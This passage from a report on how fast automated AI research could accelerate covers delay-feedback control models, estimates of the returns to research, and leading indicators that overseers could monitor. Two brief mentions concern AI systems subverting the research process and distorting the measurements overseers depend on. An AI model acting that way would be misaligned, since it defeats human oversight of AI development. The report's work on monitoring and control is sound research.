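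Van Heusden, Stewart and colleagues (2023), in *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions*, simulated policies that respond to percentage deviations in case numbers by using their logarithm. If restrictions keep infections level, a 10% excess stays at 10%. Their policy controlled the epidemic using 14-day-old hospital data, with R0 anywhere between 1.04 and 5.18. It would lose control if it reacted too hesitantly and cause large swings if it reacted too aggressively. Shorter data delays led to fewer cases and, on average, looser restrictions. The simulations assumed that the strictest measures could always stop the spread.

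### Holding AI progress to a speed limit

For a speed limit on AI capability growth, x is how far AI progress is ahead of the permitted path. In the limit of 1.44 T, T is the time this lead takes to double, which can be very different from the time capability takes to double. If AI capability doubled at regular intervals, a one-month lead would stay one month. Overseers could then steer even with long delays, if their corrections were gentle. Steering becomes hard when a lead speeds up further progress, as it would under recursive self-improvement.

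In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the last. Each doubling therefore makes progress about 1.32 times as fast, so r is ln 1.32, or about 0.27, per doubling. If a speed limit allows one doubling every 4.5 months, and progress is proportional to the research resources a company may use, then a rough estimate of r is 0.061 a month. At that rate, a lead doubles in roughly 11 months, and the longest workable delay is about 16 months.

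With Casella's margin for error, the delay would have to be under about 78 days. METR's judgment on Anthropic's models became public after 113 days, which does not include time to decide or act. If the speed limit allowed one doubling a month, the maximum delay would fall to about 111 days without the margin and 17 days with it. A low speed limit is therefore easier to enforce than a high one, because mistakes grow more slowly.

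Under a fixed cap on research resources, progress would still speed up, because better AI systems would get more out of the same resources. To hold the pace constant in this example, the cap would have to fall by about 24% with every doubling of software quality. Over 113 days at the permitted pace, the resources would become about 25% more productive, so a cap set correctly from the data would be too loose by the time it took effect.

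The linear model omits several features of AI research that could change these figures. For example, it assumes a constant r, but if r rises, a correction that used to work can become too weak.

The model also treats corrections as continuous, while real overseers review their decisions at intervals. *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time* (Beregi and Parag, 2025) simulated governments that could change policy only every 7 or 14 days. Choosing measures from short-term projections worked better than following fixed thresholds or timetables, except when reports were extremely late. The paper found Ebola potentially easier to control than COVID-19. In Beregi and Parag's model, Ebola's generation time is 15 days, compared with 6.5 for COVID-19, so fewer generations of infection pass between policy reviews held every two weeks.

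The equation's most serious omission is that a pause does not undo AI progress. In the equation, a large deviation can shrink back to zero without lasting harm, but if an AI project's first overshoot uses up the headroom, smaller swings later would not help.

Overseers can protect themselves against delay by staying well below the limit. *Viability and control of a delayed SIR epidemic* (2024) finds that a longer delay leaves fewer situations from which a government can keep intensive care within capacity, so it has to act earlier. Müller and colleagues estimated the margin a country needs when it reopens after a lockdown. If the effects take 10 to 14 days to appear, infections could grow about 20-fold before anyone notices, so the country should wait until infections fall to a twentieth of what hospitals can handle. Testing 15,000 randomly chosen people a day would reveal rapid growth within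 three to four days, so the country could reopen at a quarter of that capacity.

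## How fast automated AI research could grow

How much time overseers have to respond depends on how quickly AI research would speed up if AI systems did most of it. Economists study this with a model first built for technological progress in general. The outcome depends mainly on one number in the model, and published estimates of that number range from values at which growth fades to values at which it keeps getting faster.

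### The standard model

The model is a single equation:

**dA/dt = k A^q**

A stands for the quality of AI software. Economists usually measure it by how little computing power the software needs to reach a given level of performance. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By that measure, A doubled about every nine months. The left side of the equation is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant, and the exponent q determines how strongly that speed depends on A. Many papers call this exponent r, but this report uses r for the growth rate.

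Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

**r = k A^(q − 1)**

- If q is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- If q is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and A grows exponentially.
- If q is above 1, the growth rate rises and each doubling takes less time than the last.

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − q) times as long as the one before. If q = 0.5, each takes 41% longer than the last, and if q = 2, each takes half as long. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, each doubling took about 76% as long as the last, which corresponds to q of about 1.4.

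When q is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that their sum is finite. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. On a graph, A approaches a vertical asymptote. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The model must fail before the asymptote, but it could still describe a large part of the rise.

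Efficiency is a narrow measure of quality. A company whose AI systems become twice as efficient can run twice as many of them on the same chips, but each one is no more intelligent than before. Ord therefore describes the model as a labour explosion and something of a lower bound, because AI systems doing research could also work on making their successors more intelligent. Intelligence is harder to model because it has no natural scale. Chess programs, for instance, have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale, but their odds of beating a given player have grown exponentially.

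### Where the exponent comes from

The economist Charles Jones published the underlying theory in 1995. With W for the amount of research labour, it takes the form

**dA/dt = δ W^λ A^(1 − β)**

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

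The exponent q follows in three steps.

1. If the number of human researchers stays constant, A has the exponent 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so progress fades.
2. Once AI can do all of the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software: W = C × A.
3. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β). With constant computing power, this is the standard model, with **q = 1 + λ − β**.

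Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty of research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) gives an example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs four papers, twice as many as the first, it also takes two months, and the pace stays the same. If it needs six papers, it takes three months, and progress slows down. If it needs only three, it takes a month and a half, and progress speeds up.

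Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that, in research generally, having more people work in parallel and share their results can outweigh the extra effort each advance requires.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Eth and Davidson express the balance as the returns to research, the number of times software quality doubles when total research to date doubles once. In Jones's model, the returns equal λ/β, so progress accelerates if they are above 1. Researchers can estimate the returns before AI automates research by comparing the growth rates of software quality and human research effort.

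| Kind of software | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Learning by trial and error (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| AI software overall, growing computing power | 1–4 |
| AI software overall, fixed computing power | 0.5–2 |
| AI software overall, later revision | 1.2 |

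The figures for the five specific fields come from Epoch AI, a research group, and are very uncertain. For image recognition, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both fading and accelerating growth. From these figures, Eth and Davidson made a rough estimate of 1 to 4 for AI software overall, allowing for improvements the studies missed, such as better ways of using a trained model and entirely new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed amount of computing power. The later revision, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, has a range of 0.4 to 3.6, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

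The data have several weaknesses. The image recognition study measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which doesn't account for differences in their ability or for ideas borrowed from other fields. It also measured how efficiently companies could train AI systems, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run them. Computing power also grew quickly during the years studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from better hardware.

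Cunningham and colleagues estimated from figures for frontier AI companies that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year, which gives returns of 1, on the dividing line. Other studies they cite put efficiency growth at 3.5-fold or even tenfold a year. No public data show how much companies spend on running AI systems for research.

The speed of growth depends heavily on the returns. In an example by Eth and Davidson, AI has just taken over all AI research and the first doubling of software quality takes a month. With returns of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Quality still grows about 30-fold in ten months, so even growth that eventually fades could be very fast at first. With returns of 3, the same growth takes about ten weeks, and the fifth doubling takes less than five days.

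### Why generation time matters

An AI system can help with research only after someone has built, trained and started to use it. The standard model leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. Ord argues that economic models have neglected the delay, called the generation time, and that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote.

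If every generation takes six months, only ten generations fit into five years. Each one may improve on the last by a larger factor, which makes growth faster than exponential, but the total improvement after ten finite steps is still finite. It also stays finite if generations become shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

An asymptote requires infinitely many generations in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens only if two conditions hold:

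- The generation times shrink towards zero so quickly that their sum is finite.
- The improvements do not shrink so quickly that their sum is also finite.

AI capability can reach an asymptote even if every generation adds the same fixed amount, as long as the total time for all generations is finite. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, the total is two years. There is no asymptote if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, because that total grows without limit. Ord illustrates the finite case with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who imagined AI researchers that double the speed of computer chips in two years. Because they run on the chips they improve, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

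Generation times are unlikely to fall to zero, since companies need some time to run experiments and train new systems. Ord considers it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have four phases:

1. AI capability grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI systems take over more of the work and generations get shorter. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential.
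3. Generation time reaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Capability approaches a limit, for example because little room for improvement remains, and growth levels off.

Rising growth rates alone would not show that an asymptote was coming. If a measure of capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, and the pattern continued, it would never reach infinity. Measuring the returns to research over a limited period cannot rule an explosion in or out either, because the outcome also depends on what happens later. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, especially for the main phases of training. He also warns that growth without an asymptote could still be dangerous, since even a tenfold speedup in research would fit a decade of progress into a year.

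### How long each feedback loop takes

AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to produce more chips. Davidson and colleagues estimated how long each of these feedback loops takes and how likely each is to keep accelerating on its own after full automation.

| What AI improves | Main source of delay | Length of delay | Chance of acceleration |
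|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new frontier AI system | About 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making enough new chips | Many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories | Years | 80% |

These probabilities are judgments that ignore human obstacles such as regulation or war. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, because robots that can build everything needed for chip production could also build more robots. The software loop is the most urgent for overseers, because it has the shortest delay and Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate it first. Some software improvements take much less than three months, because companies can refine a trained system without training a new one.

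Factories can start making a newly designed chip within weeks, but replacing the existing stock takes longer. Sales of Nvidia's AI chips have doubled about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need roughly a year to make as many new chips as already exist. Better chip designs and new factories could keep progress going if software improvements ran out, and they estimate a 90% chance that all three loops together would accelerate.

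### The case for slower growth

Automated AI researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as to run. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and 10% on the final training of its models, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If a company has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers may have to wait for results.

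Researchers' salaries account for around a third of the cost of developing AI models. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, a 1% increase in research labour without more computing power would increase research effort by only about a third of a percent. By this rough calculation, returns of 1 to 4 would fall to between 0.3 and 1.3, so progress would fade across most of the range.

How fast automated AI research could grow depends on how easily extra labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu studied this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether experiments need more computing power as AI models get larger.

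Eth and Davidson offer several replies to this objection. More efficient software makes experiments use less computing power, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully, catch mistakes before starting and stop as soon as they have a useful result. Small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of its GPT-4 model from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. These replies are plausible, but nobody has tested them with a large automated workforce and a fixed number of chips.

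Some algorithms may also be useful only with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large AI models than for small ones. If this is inherent to how algorithms work, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might discover improvements they cannot use. But companies may have focused on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more chips. In that case, AI researchers could look for algorithms that work with the chips they have. Obtaining more chips may take longer in future. In one projection, Epoch AI assumes that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds a year to the time needed to obtain it.

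#### Training time and parallel work

A new AI system cannot help with research until its training is finished. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could use ten times as much effective computing power to train a new system and still finish in a third of the time. This would shorten the time between generations but leave less of each gain for making systems more capable.

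More researchers also help only if they can do useful work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) points out that standard models put no limit on how many can. They imply that a large enough team could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, even though engineers have to find, make and test improvements in sequence. AI research faces similar limits, because some calculations depend on the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work.

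Trammell concludes that an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the tools for coordinating researchers improve. If the tools keep up with the growing workforce, the standard model holds. If they improve more slowly, the explosion could take longer, or automation might raise the growth rate once rather than indefinitely. Automated researchers have an advantage in coordinating because they can share code and experiment records instantly and new copies need no training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together.

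#### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

If AI completed half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be only twice as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The last few tasks could therefore limit the speed of research for a long time, and research could then accelerate suddenly once AI learned to do them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how this could produce a temporary growth spurt. AI might become very good at improving one part of the training process but do little for another. Once the first part costs almost nothing, the second accounts for nearly all the remaining cost, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve that part too. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

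Acceleration could also be limited to skills that are easy to test, such as programming and optimising algorithms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. This argument is weaker against rapid progress inside AI companies, where far fewer people and organisations have to adapt. The feedback loop needs only the skills that improve AI, so it could accelerate while the rest of the economy changes little. Progress on easily tested tasks might also lead to discoveries that help with open-ended ones.

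#### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Each extra point corresponds to roughly a 15% improvement in algorithms, so if returns to research are 1, acceleration can sustain itself when each point also increases research effort by at least 15%.

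To estimate the actual increase, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain. They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

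Small changes in the assumptions could reverse this result. If the whole productivity gain had come with the last eight points instead of all 16, the recent figure would be 17% per point. If algorithms improve tenfold each year, which is the highest estimate, the returns to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

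Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper list, in a note about it, several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they say a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. As in Burtsev's model, a company below the threshold can still make fast progress by spending more.

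### Five scenarios

The evidence fits very different outcomes, so overseers need to plan for more than one speed. The pace multiplier m stays constant in four of the following scenarios.

| Scenario | Time per baseline-year | Baseline-years in the first year | Baseline-years in the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| m = 4 | 3 months | 4 | 4 |
| m = 10 | About 5 weeks | 10 | 10 |
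| m = 13 | 4 weeks | 13 | 13 |
| Halving times | 26 weeks, then 13, then 6.5, then 4 each | 4.6 | 13 |

A pace of 2 is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might at first shorten the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to one or two months. Software progress would then be three to six times as fast, a range that includes a pace of 4. A pace of 10 matches Ord's example of a decade of progress in a year, and a pace of 13 means a year of progress at the baseline rate every four weeks.

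In the scenario with halving times, each AI generation brings one baseline-year of progress and takes half as long as the last, down to a minimum of four weeks. This minimum is an assumption, about a third of the three months that Davidson and colleagues give for training a frontier system. Without it, infinitely many generations would fit into the first 52 weeks. Progress reaches 13 times the baseline pace after about 45 weeks, when generations reach the minimum length, and stays at that pace.

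For each baseline-year to take half as long as the last, returns to research would have to be about 2.7, assuming that a baseline-year triples software efficiency and ignoring duplicated effort. That is within the range of 0.4 to 3.6 but far above the central estimate of 1.2. At 1.2, each baseline-year would take about 83% as long as the last. Starting from a pace of 2, AI would then make about 2.2 baseline-years of progress in the first year, which would be hard to distinguish from the 2 it would make at a constant pace.

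## What could be measured and how early each measure would move

A moderate acceleration looks much like steady progress at first, so overseers who measured only progress would detect it late. Other measures should move earlier, because AI systems have to take over research work before that work becomes more productive, and it has to become more productive before it yields better AI systems.

| When it would move | Indicator | Who holds the data |
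|---|---|---|
| First: research process | Share of research led by AI | Companies |
| | Researchers' time | Companies |
| | Spending on computing power compared with salaries | Companies, with rough outside estimates |
| | Generation time of training runs | Companies (outsiders see release dates) |
| Second: research efficiency | Experiments needed per result | Companies, and outside testers for released models |
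| | Algorithmic gains | Companies, with rough outside estimates |
| Last: outputs | Pretraining loss | Companies |
| | Capability indices | Companies and outside evaluators |
| | Length of tasks completed | Outside evaluators |
| | Discoveries in other fields | Anyone, once published |

This order is an inference, since nobody has observed a runaway acceleration, and it applies only to acceleration that AI causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote at most a few percent of the company's code at that time, so measures of automation would not have shown the acceleration.

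### The research process

The most direct early measure is the share of research that AI leads. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index that grades the company's research and development by level of automation. Claude collaborates with people at level 3, leads the work at level 4 and is fully autonomous at level 5. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Korean-language *Anthropic discloses three indicators for measuring the speed of its AI development* (Park, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5.

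The share that Claude led therefore doubled about every five and a half weeks, or faster. It can double fewer than two more times before it reaches 100%. If it follows an S-shaped curve from 1% in February through 26% in August, it will pass 90% around the end of January 2027 and have little room to rise further. Overseers would then have to watch the share at level 5 instead.

The share is also a weak measure of speed, since even completing 26% of the work instantly would make research only 35% faster. Anthropic's own models graded the work. Park notes that outside verification would need a method shared by all companies, and a third party or another company's model to check the grading model.

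The result also depends on how a company divides research into tasks. Epoch AI has published a list of more than sixty tasks in six categories, with each task rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A fixed list like this would stop a company from raising its share by splitting easy work into more pieces. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt and asks readers to report missing tasks.

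#### Code

The share of code written by AI is one of the easiest measures to update because companies can count code automatically. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to The State of AI. The latest figure, for September, is more than 90% (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026), so this measure has little room left to rise.

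AI can also write a high share of code while raising productivity only modestly. One guess, from a post on the blog of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce very low-value code.

The amount of code has no ceiling, but it is hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined Anthropic's report that each contributor added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped them with nothing else. In the simplest version of his model, research output per person then grows with the square root of the amount of code:

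**√8 ≈ 2.8**

The main weakness is that new code may be worth less than old code. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is about 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. People may also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa considers about 2.5 a reasonable central estimate, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

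Infobae reports that by the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. By Kwa's formula, this would be a 6.7-fold gain in research output. Although the two code figures have different baselines, a jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter probably reflects a change in how people write code more than in how much research they complete.

#### Time, money and computing power

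In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose metrics that do not depend on code. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. The table lists the metrics they recommend to particular organisations.

| Metric | Who would collect it | Difficulty for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Companies | Low |
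| Staff surveys about speedups | Companies, using surveys that third parties design | Low |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Companies | High |
| Number of researchers | Companies, and third parties from public sources | Low |
| How companies divide computing power | Companies, third parties and governments | Low |
| Capital share of research spending | Companies and governments | Low |
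| How researchers spend their time | Companies, using software that third parties build | Medium |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Companies, third parties and governments | Low |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Companies | Low |
| Incidents in which AI subverts the research process | Companies and governments | Medium |
| Reviews of how well past oversight worked | Companies | High |

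How researchers spend their time could give an early sign because people change how they work before results improve. If AI takes over coding and experiments, researchers should spend less time on those tasks and more on choosing projects and checking results. A company could measure this with time-tracking software. But researchers also free up time when they stop checking AI's work, so freed time could reflect either better automation or worse oversight.

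The capital share is the part of research spending that goes to computing power and other equipment instead of people. It is now roughly two-thirds, based on the earlier estimate that salaries make up around a third of the cost of developing AI models. It should rise as AI systems replace labour, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for a larger training run, and it falls when competition pushes up salaries.

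A more specific measure is the computing power that AI systems use while doing research. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in the share used for coding by AI, which implies a doubling about every four weeks. Companies have detailed records of computing power, and Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), but sorting it by purpose is difficult. Anthropic did this for one week in July 2026 and found that safety research used 6% of the computing power for AI research. Park writes that outsiders could check such a figure by rerunning the classification on a random sample. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR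 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Generation time is easy to calculate if a company records when each AI system starts to help with research. Outsiders usually see only release dates, and CSET found that companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. Generation time can also miss improvements that companies make to an existing model without training a new one.

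### Research efficiency

If shortages of computing power for experiments could stop an acceleration, overseers need to know how much AI systems learn from each experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so the results depended on how well a model chose experiments, not how well it programmed.

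On a test of eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of AI models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This is evidence that automated researchers would not spend most of their time waiting for computing power. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments for a frontier training run may require knowledge that small tasks do not test.

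Anthropic has measured Claude's research judgment by comparing its choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real internal research sessions. Claude's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Difficult points may not be typical of research, and someone still has to judge which choice was better.

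The other main measure of efficiency is algorithmic gains, the fall in the computing power needed for the same performance. Public estimates range from about threefold to tenfold a year, which is too wide a range to reveal a moderate acceleration. Companies can make better estimates because they know how they trained each model. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw Anthropic's estimates but could not describe them publicly.

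### Outputs

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the company refines it for particular uses. Companies can calculate it during training, so it should move before the other outputs. OpenAI (November 2026) published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and METR calculated from it that improvement had sped up sharply. Loss also falls when a company uses more data or computing power, so a faster fall does not by itself show that research has become more productive. Losses are hard to compare between companies unless they test their models on the same text.

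The Epoch Capabilities Index combines test results using item response theory, a statistical method also used in exams, which estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace draws on this internal index.

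METR's time horizon expresses ability as the length of a task. Understanding AI, a newsletter, explains that METR hired programmers and timed them on each task. One task, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took them about eight hours. METR then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* points out that a second figure, based on an 80% success rate, is always much shorter than the 50% horizon and more useful for deciding what to delegate without review.

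By mid-2026, the time horizon was doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months earlier on, The Next Web reports. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software, where success is easy to check, and long ones are scarce. METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Timing a week-long task means paying a person to work on it for a week, so the test becomes slower and more expensive to extend as models improve.

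Output measures may also give different dates for the start of an acceleration. Epoch AI dates the 2024 acceleration to April on its own index and to October on METR's time horizon. Its analysis includes a model from November 2025, 19 months after the earlier date.

Discoveries in other fields, such as mathematical proofs, are likely to come last. Outsiders can check them without access to a company, but when they appear depends on which problems the company chooses and when it publishes. CSET warns that the gap between public models and those inside companies may widen if research accelerates. Outsiders' information would then be most out of date when progress was fastest.

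### Staff surveys

Surveying researchers about how much AI helps them takes little effort, and a company can do it often. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 people. The fourfold productivity gain mentioned earlier also came from a staff survey.

People are poor judges of such speedups. In METR's trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, so users can be wrong even about whether a tool helps them. The trial is weak evidence about current AI systems, and Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI, which Anthropic's staff do not share.

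METR began a larger trial in August 2025 but judged the data unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). According to Kwa, a randomised trial was impossible because developers preferred to use AI. It therefore becomes harder to measure the error in survey answers as AI becomes more useful.

Surveys can also support reassuring conclusions too easily. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as part of its case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's May 2026 review found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was flawed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that conclusion on other evidence, including its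 own tests. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

Even an accurate survey would not measure the pace of progress, which depends on computing power as well as labour. Kwa guesses that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive for overall research to go twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around 5. Anthropic has said doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observes, or about 40 if that gain is fourfold. A true fourfold gain would mean that the pace of progress had more than doubled, nearly doubled or hardly changed, depending on which estimate is right.

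### Saturated tests

A test stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it. Suppose the chance of solving a task follows the S-shaped curve commonly used in item response theory. A one-unit gain in ability then raises one model's score from 50% to 73%, but a better model's score only from 95% to 98%. So a steady acceleration in ability could look like a slowdown on a test that models have nearly solved.

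METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, according to Bot Mutiny. An index postpones the problem by giving harder tests more weight as models improve, but evaluators have to keep writing those tests. If new tests take a fixed time to write, evaluators will run out of them sooner as progress speeds up. They would need harder tests ready before an alarm, since they may not have time to write them afterwards.

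### What more data cannot settle

CSET warned that better indicators might not end the dispute over whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. If the share of research that AI leads rose from 26% to 60%, people who expect acceleration could take this as a sign that research was approaching full automation, while sceptics could reply that AI had finished the easy tasks and would stall on the rest. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's data but still found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

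Part of the disagreement is about the future, which, as Ord argued, cannot be measured. Suppose that four successive AI generations take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months and that each brings the same improvement. If the times keep halving, infinitely many generations fit into two years. If they stay at 1.5 months, growth continues at a constant rate, and if they lengthen again, growth slows. All three futures are identical for the first 22.5 months, so data from that period could neither prove nor rule out a coming explosion.

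Overseers do not have to settle this before they act. They need to know how much progress AI will make before a response takes effect, and recent data on pace and generation time can help them estimate that over a few months. Despite its doubts, CSET also recommends collecting more indicators. It found that the existing evidence depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

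All of these measurements could also become less reliable if the AI systems that overseers monitor distort them.

### Combining early warning with confirmation

The earliest usable warning would probably come from three measures together: the share of research that AI leads on a fixed list of tasks, the computing power that AI systems use for research, and generation time. Companies can update the first two frequently, using records they already keep. A rise in both would mean AI was doing more of the work, and shorter generations would mean the results were feeding back into research sooner.

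These measures would also produce false alarms. The share of research that Claude led rose at least 26-fold in six months, while METR put Anthropic's pace at only about twice the baseline. An alarm based on that share alone would already have gone off in 2026. Such an alarm would justify an investigation, but it would be a weak reason to halt research.

Research efficiency, measured on tasks the models have not seen, would provide the best confirmation. If AI systems do more of the work and also need fewer experiments for each result, a shortage of computing power is less likely to stop the acceleration. Pretraining loss and a capability index with unsaturated tests could then show whether the gains had reached new models. Staff surveys could help explain the other measures, but they are too unreliable to trigger or cancel an alarm.

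Outside overseers would need company data to measure most of this. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR could use internal test results for unreleased models, training and staffing data, and staff surveys. The public received much less. Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version described a true factor above 2 as plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the company was far below its threshold or almost at it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets but could hide an acceleration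 at a single company.

If the process measures move three months before a capability index does, they add half a baseline-year of headroom at a pace multiplier of 2, and two and a half baseline-years at 10. Overseers would lose that headroom if they waited for the index before preparing a response. They could instead start preparing when the process measures move, and decide whether to act once research efficiency confirms the change.

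## Telling a real acceleration from noise, and the case of 2025 and 2026

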